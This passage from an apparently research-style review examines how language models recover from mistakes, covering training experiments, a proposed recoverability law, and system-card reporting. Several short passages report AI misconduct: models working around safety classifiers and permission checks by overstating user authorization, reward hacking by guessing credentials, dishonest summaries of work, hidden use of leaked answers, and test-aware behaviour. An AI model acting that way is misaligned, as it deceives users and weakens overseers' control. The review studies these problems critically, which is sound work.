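*Pigeonholing* compares preference training with RLVR on the same problem. The researchers trained three chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about either science or people's mental states. In the ordinary versions of the training, the models saw only the question, while in the others the prompt also contained a wrong answer and the training still favored the right one. The RLVR algorithm was PPO.

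They then tested the models on the same kinds of question and on new question sets, after the assistant had given a wrong answer in three earlier turns or after the user had suggested one. These are average accuracies over the three models:

| Training | Science and general reasoning: assistant's errors / user's error | Social reasoning: assistant's errors / user's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 / 40.9 | 34.6 / 25.3 |
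| Ordinary DPO | 41.1 / 41.5 | 35.7 / 26.3 |
| DPO with errors | 41.7 / 43.7 | 55.0 / 47.6 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 42.3 / 35.1 | 39.5 / 30.2 |
| RLVR with errors | 49.2 / 50.7 | 63.5 / 53.8 |

The paper lists identical scores under both kinds of error for one model and question set, probably by mistake, so small differences between its scores are weak evidence. The 34–60% gains it highlights are relative increases over the ordinary version of each method.

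Ordinary DPO changed accuracy after an error by only about one point in every column. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether preference training reduces recovery, and it fits better with such training failing to teach recovery than with it suppressing recovery. But the models had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show what their original preference stage did. The models were also trained on right and wrong answers to short questions, while most preference data concern the quality of long answers.

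DPO with errors worked well on social reasoning but hardly at all on science and general reasoning. For the strongest model, Qwen3-4B, it scored slightly higher than RLVR on social questions after the assistant's errors (66.5 against 65.2). RLVR's advantage was clearest in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model.

Ordinary RLVR could even make a model more easily misled. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a science question, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 71.6% before this training to 14.4% after it. The other two models improved slightly or moderately on the same test, so the drop isn't typical, but rewarding right answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will resist wrong suggestions. If no training prompt contains a wrong suggestion, the reward never depends on how the model responds to one.

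Some of the gain on social questions came from the models getting better at answering them. After RLVR with errors, the models averaged 63.5 with errors in the prompt, higher than the 54.3 that the untrained models averaged without errors. On science and general reasoning, the untrained models averaged 55.2 without errors, so RLVR with errors restored a little more than half of the points lost to the assistant's errors.

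The benefit mostly disappeared when the models faced their own mistakes. They answered each question up to three times in a row and could see their earlier answers. At the third attempt on a set of graduate-level science questions, RLVR with errors averaged 43.6% and ordinary RLVR 40.2%, while DPO with errors averaged 37.9% and ordinary DPO 36.7%. On a set of social questions, both methods gained about one point. The researchers explain that when someone misleads a model, their training preserves an ability the model already has. When a model gets a question wrong by itself, it often can't answer that question, so resisting the earlier error doesn't give it the right answer.

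### Why synthetic errors failed

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative to reinforcement learning that takes less compute and works for self-driving cars. Engineers can shift a car's simulated position during training and teach it to steer back into its lane. The equivalent for a language model is to insert a mistake into a correct solution and train the model to correct it.

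The experiments used three chat models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. In the other version's training data, 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. As in S2R, the wrong steps did not count toward the loss.

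Error training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five points. On Sudoku it added about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and nothing for Gemma 3. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and let the model continue. Some of the errors were synthetic, and the rest came from the version trained on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Flags synthetic errors | Flags natural errors |
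|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |

Flagging an error often didn't lead to a repair. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the synthetic errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In another 38% of the natural cases, it announced a mistake and then got the step wrong again. Wu and colleagues write that the model almost always repeated the original wrong step when this happened, but they also put repetitions at 25% of its failures, which would be fewer than that implies.

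Their explanation is that the synthetic errors differed from the models' own, but the difference was not that the injected mistakes looked unrealistic. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural calculation errors per model and sampled 10,000 synthetic errors at the point where each one occurred. The exact natural error appeared at least once in 95–99% of cases, and many of the natural errors were common among the synthetic ones.

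The important difference is probably where the errors occur. Wu and colleagues placed their errors at random, so most fell on steps that the model could do. A model that would calculate 17 × 6 as 102 can detect that 112 is wrong. When it produces 112 itself, 112 is usually its best guess, so it doesn't detect an error. If it flags a mistake anyway and recalculates in the same way, it will probably get 112 again. This would explain both the missed errors and the repeated ones, and it fits the finding that more random sampling made little difference to how many errors the models corrected.

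Fine-tuning on real reasoning traces seems to have worked much better, since training a chat model on Tsui's 5,306 traces greatly reduced its blind spot. However, that test used errors the model had not made itself, and Qwen2.5 also did very well on synthetic errors after error training, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

S2R compares the training data more fairly, though it measures overall accuracy rather than recovery. Its SFT examples contain the model's own failed attempts, which removes most of the mismatch. With the two Qwen models, these examples worked about as well as real traces and far better than ordinary solutions. With Llama, real traces raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, while the examples containing the model's own failures raised it by only 0.1. Kumar and colleagues also gained little from SFT on the starting model's own errors. Training on a model's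 own errors therefore isn't enough by itself. Real traces may help because they show other ways of checking a result, which a model needs if its usual method produced the mistake. Testing Tsui's fine-tuned model on errors that it made and left uncorrected would show whether its new ability extends to them.

### Rejecting a step before it enters the prefix

Xiong and colleagues' self-step rejection aims to keep mistakes out of a model's answer so that the model doesn't need to recover from them. The model writes a step of up to 2,048 tokens, and a small add-on to the same model decides whether to keep it. If the add-on rejects the step, the software deletes it and the model tries again from the text before it. The model's other weights stay unchanged.

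Xiong and colleagues label the add-on's training data by recoverability. They estimate V at the start of a problem and after each step, then find the first step at which V has clearly fallen below a fixed fraction of its starting value. With a permitted loss of 30% and a starting V of 0.90, the limit is 0.63. The add-on learns to reject the step that crosses the limit and to accept the steps before it. Later steps get no label, because they may be good steps that build on an earlier problem. The add-on also learns to rank alternative steps from the same prefix, so that it can't succeed just by recognizing hard problems. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts its decisions according to whether the final answer is right.

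The researchers tested three reasoning models on five sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Ordinary generation | Random rejection | Self-step rejection | Tokens used, relative to ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 1.40× |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 1.28× |

The gains of 5.4 to 10.1 points are large for so little extra text. Rejecting steps at random helped only gpt-oss-20b, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the right steps to reject. Forcing the models to continue when they would have stopped, which Wu and colleagues describe as appending "Wait", raised accuracy only for gpt-oss-20b, by 2.8 points. It lowered the other two models' accuracy and used up to twice as many tokens.

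The labels matter a great deal. When Xiong and colleagues trained the add-on to reject every step below the limit, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1% and it used more tokens. Methods that generate several complete answers and combine them or choose among them were still 0.5 to 3.8 points more accurate, but the best of them used more than seven times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

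Self-step rejection lowers s, the rate of slips in the earlier formula, but doesn't change r, the rate of recovery after a slip. The model is therefore no better at correcting a bad step that gets past the add-on. Lowering s may still be more useful than raising r for agents, since they can't undo some of their mistakes.

### Searching, failing and going back

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) let a model delete its own work after a mistake. Their framework, Pyligent, numbers the steps of an answer. At each point, the model can add a step, finish, or go back to an earlier step and give a reason. If it goes back, the software removes everything after that step and can insert a short note on what failed, so the model doesn't try the same thing again.

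Pyligent begins with SFT on correct solutions. The model then explores alternatives from various points in these solutions while a program checks every step. Pyligent turns the successful branches into examples of continuing and the failed ones into examples of going back, then runs a second round of SFT on both. The method doesn't need preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

Beresnev and colleagues grade each return by where it lands. Suppose that steps 1 and 2 are right and steps 3 and 4 are wrong:

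| Grade | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | names a step that doesn't exist, or the one it is already on | back to 4 |
| Valid | returns to an earlier step, but not clearly a useful one | back to 3 |
| Correct | leaves the wrong branch but also discards good work | back to 1 |
| Perfect | returns to the last right step before the mistake | back to 2 |

The clearest gain came on a maze-like task in which the model sees only the exits from its current position and may not discover a wrong turn until several moves later. With 300 training examples, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 3.8% of the mazes after SFT on correct solutions alone and 76.5% with Pyligent. With Pyligent, 47.7% of the model's returns were perfect. These results agree with Wei and Kim's theorem that a model learns nothing about leaving a dead end from flawless examples.

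Other tasks showed smaller gains. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 65% to 82% on small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty and from 48% to 66% on the hardest ones. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, it went from 29% to 50%. (The paper's abstract puts this gain at 13 points, but its detailed results give 21.)

In Blocksworld, only 14.4% of the returns were perfect. Most of the improvement came from the model choosing its next move better, rather than from going back. Pyligent solved nearly 700 tasks that the model trained only on correct solutions did not, and going back helped in just over 11% of these.

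When Beresnev and colleagues trained Pyligent on the failed Sudoku branches three times instead of once, the quality of its returns improved, but it usually solved fewer puzzles. A model that goes back to the right place still has to find a better way forward. In all of these tasks, a program can also detect exactly when a step is wrong, but no such program exists for most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

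## Should recoverability be a stated target of training and testing?

Developers have good reason to test recovery at every stage of training and publish the results. They have less reason to reward corrections directly, because a model can then earn more reward by making a mistake and correcting it than by being right the first time.

### The case for a target

The argument for making recoverability a stated target assumes that task scores don't show how well a model recovers, that some error is nearly certain on long tasks, so success depends on recovery, and that developers can train recovery separately from first-try accuracy. If all three assumptions hold, developers who look only at task scores are neglecting a useful ability they could improve.

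The first premise follows from the slip-and-recovery formula. A model that slips in 10% of its answers and recovers from 10% of those slips scores 91%, and so does a model that slips in 20% and recovers from 55%. But a user who sees only finished answers may not care which model wrote them. If harder questions tripled both slip rates, the models would still tie, at 73%.

The two models' accuracy diverges when errors come from outside the model. Suppose a faulty tool introduces an error into another 20% of each model's tasks, and each model repairs these errors at its usual rate. The first model's accuracy falls to 73%, and the second's only to 82%. Ordinary scores are therefore least informative about agents, which depend on tools and on other people's data.

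For the second premise, suppose each step of a task goes wrong 1% of the time. A run of 200 steps then contains two errors on average, and only 0.99 to the power 200, or 13%, of runs contain none. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors and a repaired error leaves no trace, a run of t steps succeeds with probability (1 − s(1 − r))^t, where s is the error rate per step:

| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | Successful 200-step runs |
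|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 13% |
| 0.5% | none | 37% |
| 1% | 50% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.1% | none | 82% |

The 13% figure depends on errors being independent. If half of all runs had no errors and the other half had a 2% error rate per step, the average rate would still be 1%, but 51% of runs would be error-free. Real errors probably cluster, since some tasks are harder than others and one mistake can lead to the next.

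Current models also complete very long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form that software can check step by step. They almost certainly made and fixed mistakes along the way. But proof-checking software rejects a faulty step at once, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models notice errors without such feedback.

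The third premise is true of some errors. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning helped agents after an injected wrong action without helping them in ordinary situations. Training has done less for errors that models make themselves. In *Pigeonholing*, for example, most of the benefit disappeared when the models faced their own wrong answers. A developer could therefore meet a recovery target mostly on errors that its model would never make.

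### Objections and replies

In the table above, preventing half of all errors helps exactly as much as repairing half of them, which suggests that developers should do whichever takes fewer resources. That may often be prevention. Xiong and colleagues' self-step rejection raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points without making the models any better at recovering. However, a model can't prevent a tool from failing. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) tested agents whose tools returned errors, malformed data or changed formats. An agent with no recovery method completed 38.2% of its tasks, and one with the best method 94.7%.

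*SecondChance* found errors that couldn't be undone in about a third of the runs it traced. Such errors are a reason to keep prevention as a separate target. Recovery still matters after them, because an agent that can't reverse a wrong order can still stop, tell the user and avoid adding to the damage. A test should score those responses separately instead of counting every irreparable error as a failed recovery.

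An agent under pressure to recover might also treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic doesn't attribute them to training in recovery. But a test that checked only the final result could count such a workaround as a success, so recovery tests should also require the agent to stay within its permissions.

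Rewarding corrections could teach a model to make mistakes so that it can correct them. The bonus in SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method, creates this incentive whenever its constant α is above 1. The model's first attempts still became more accurate, however.

Badly designed rewards can affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks that contain them, though. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training environments had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related cheating spread to environments the model hadn't trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. This case didn't involve deliberate mistakes.

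The best way to avoid encouraging deliberate mistakes is to give a corrected answer no more reward than one without errors. RLVR already does this, and a small length penalty means that a deliberate detour lowers the total reward. Developers can also start training from prefixes that already contain an error, as *Pigeonholing* did. The model is then rewarded for recovering from mistakes without having a chance to earn more by making them.

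Deliberate mistakes could distort a test as well. Suppose a model slips on 50 of 1,000 answers and corrects 10 of them, a recovery rate of 20%. If it then adds a trivial mistake to 100 of its clean answers and corrects every one, its recovery rate rises to 73% (110 of 150), while its accuracy stays at 96%. The distortion would be visible in the slip rate, which rises from 5% to 15%, so any published recovery rate on a model's own errors should include the slip rate.

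More revision can spoil right answers too, and the danger grows as models improve. If a model's accuracy is A, and a review fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share g of its right ones, the review helps only if

(1 − A)·f > A·g

If a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers (f = 20%) and starts at 90% accuracy, revision lowers its overall accuracy once it spoils more than 2.2% of its right answers. At 97% accuracy, the limit is 0.6%. Training can reduce spoiling, which was the main effect of SCoRe in mathematics, but a target that counted only successful corrections would give developers no reason to reduce it.

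Finally, checks cost money. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 500-token check after each of 200 steps costs $4, plus the cost of processing the earlier text again. If the checks repaired half of the errors in the table's first row, they would raise the success rate from 13% to 37%. The added cost is small for a software migration but probably too high for a routine customer service chat. But cost doesn't explain every missing check. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on an earlier Anthropic system card, Mythos 5 sometimes skipped verification that would have cost almost nothing.

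### A proposed law for agents that use tools

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu propose a single number for recoverability. Their paper first appeared in January 2026, and they revised it in October. The number is expected recovery regret, the average extra loss of an agent compared with the best possible one:

ERR(π) = average of [L(π) − L(π*)]

Here π is the agent's way of responding to failures, and π* is the best possible way. The loss L adds up a penalty for each step, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. The penalty is 1 if the step ends in an unresolved tool failure and 0 otherwise, plus a smaller amount for the tokens the step used.

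Nobody knows the best possible response, so the paper estimates regret from an efficiency score:

ES = RR / (1 + 0.5·C)

RR is the share of tasks completed, and C is the token cost as a fraction of the highest cost observed. The paper claims a law that ERR is approximately (1 − ES)/(1 − γ), where the discount γ is 0.9, which makes ERR about 10 times (1 − ES). For FORTIFY, the best method, ES is 0.814, so the law predicts a regret of 1.86, and the paper reports an observed regret of 1.87. For the agent with no recovery method, the law predicts 6.88 and the paper reports 7.17.

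There are several reasons to doubt this close agreement. The paper defines observed regret relative to the best method it tested, so that method's regret should be exactly zero, but the lowest value in the results is 1.87. Subtracting 1.87 from every figure would satisfy the definition, but the law's prediction for FORTIFY would then be off by 1.86.

The derivation has a similar problem because it replaces 1 − RR with 1 − ES, assuming they are nearly equal. For FORTIFY, they are 0.053 and 0.186, so without the replacement the law would predict 0.53 instead of 1.86. The derivation also absorbs an unknown constant into the definition of the score, so the theory doesn't determine the size of the regret that the law is supposed to predict.

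The tests across different settings are weaker than they seem. FORTIFY's efficiency score is between 0.813 and 0.816 on all four benchmarks, so they all test the law at almost the same point. Regret and efficiency are also both derived from failures and token use in the same runs, so some agreement between them is expected.

The law ranks the five recovery methods in the same order as the plain success rate, so it adds nothing for ranking them. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that two alternative formulas also preserve this order, but argue that only theirs predicts the size of the regret.

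A bigger limitation is that the paper's "recovery rate" is the share of tasks completed when tools misbehave. It doesn't start from a known error, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that repaired a mistake from one that never made any. The law also assumes that recovery leaves no lasting changes, which excludes many of the agents for which recovery matters most, such as those that alter accounts and settings. The tests compared recovery methods on open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so they provide no evidence about preference fine-tuning. Penalizing token use is sensible, but V on shared faulty prefixes is a better basis for a target.

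### Calibration as a parallel case

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes a similar proposal for calibration. It argues that every benchmark result should include a calibration score next to the main score, and that reviewers should treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method. Two models that are both right 90% of the time aren't equally useful if only one of them is less confident when it is wrong.

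Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3. None included a calibration score, although all included results on dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had shown how RLHF affected calibration, but reports for later releases left this out. They suspect that training damages calibration partly because nobody measures it.

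That explanation could apply to recovery as well, but it comes from a position paper with no new experiments, and GPT-4 offers mixed evidence for it. OpenAI measured and published the damage to GPT-4's calibration, yet calibration still didn't become a standard part of its reports. Reporting another metric may not change how anyone trains a model.

Recovery is also harder to measure than calibration. A calibration score requires only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was correct, and most benchmarks can already supply both. Developers can't score recovery from existing results, because they need many continuations of a text with a known error and of a matching text without the error.

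The work on calibration does offer a lesson about scoring. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can have a perfect expected calibration error, but it can't have a perfect Brier score unless its answers are all right or all wrong. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and a model minimizes it only by giving the true probabilities. A recovery score likewise needs to keep a model from gaining by making mistakes deliberately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalize a confident wrong answer more than "I don't know". A recovery test could similarly penalize a hidden error more than one the model admits it can't fix.

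### What developers report now

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages, and none of its headings concerns recovery or self-correction. The closest results are about honesty. The model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. It was about as likely as most earlier models to use answers leaked into its coding environment without telling the user.

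Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, includes a related measure. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This measure is valuable for assessing disclosure, but it doesn't show whether a model repairs the failures it discloses.

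Anthropic's older *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer in method, because it includes a test that resamples transcripts from the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Resampling from a point just after a mistake would estimate V. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the same card, lists scores for coding agents on six traits, including verification and adaptability. These two traits probably overlap with recovery, but neither score separates it from general skill.

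The newest Anthropic card covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews what is new in the card, under headings that include impossible tasks, cheating during training and honesty. None of the headings is about recovery, but the review might omit a recovery test carried over from earlier cards.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model misbehaves, which is a different question from whether it recovers from its mistakes. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. A monitoring system on this scale could also count ordinary mistakes and record whether the model repaired them and told the user.

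All of these results describe finished models, so even a recovery score alongside them wouldn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

### What a recovery report could contain

A useful report would give the same few measures after each stage of training. Here is one with invented figures:

| Measure | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 91% | 96% |
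| Answers with a slip | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Recovery from own slips | 30% | 22% | 45% |
| Recovery from shared errors | 40% | 33% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the same prefixes without the error | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Right answers spoiled on review | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Errors disclosed to the user | 35% | 20% | 60% |
| Average tokens per answer | 400 | 420 | 2,500 |

Accuracy rises at every stage, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal a problem. The fall from 40% to 33% on shared errors shows that preference tuning made this imaginary model worse at recovering, since its accuracy on the matching prefixes barely changed. The fall from 30% to 22% on its own errors would not be enough evidence on its own, because the remaining errors might be harder to recover from. Later training more than makes up for the loss, but with six times as many tokens.

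For agents, the report should also separate errors shown to be repairable from the rest, and include some tasks that no program can grade. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models often barely try on work that is very hard to check, so recovery rates measured on mathematics may overstate recovery on such work.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and an injected error is an obvious clue. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behavior. A monitoring system could supply recovery rates from ordinary use, which would be a useful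 check on rates from injected errors.

The basic test is cheap. If three checkpoints each continued 500 faulty prefixes and 500 error-free versions of them 16 times, they would produce 48,000 continuations. With 500 tokens in each prefix and 1,000 in each continuation, this would cost about $2,100 even at the public price of Fable 5.2. Finding the first wrong step in each model's own answers would cost extra, and testing agents would cost far more, because every continuation needs its own copy of the files and accounts that the agent can change.
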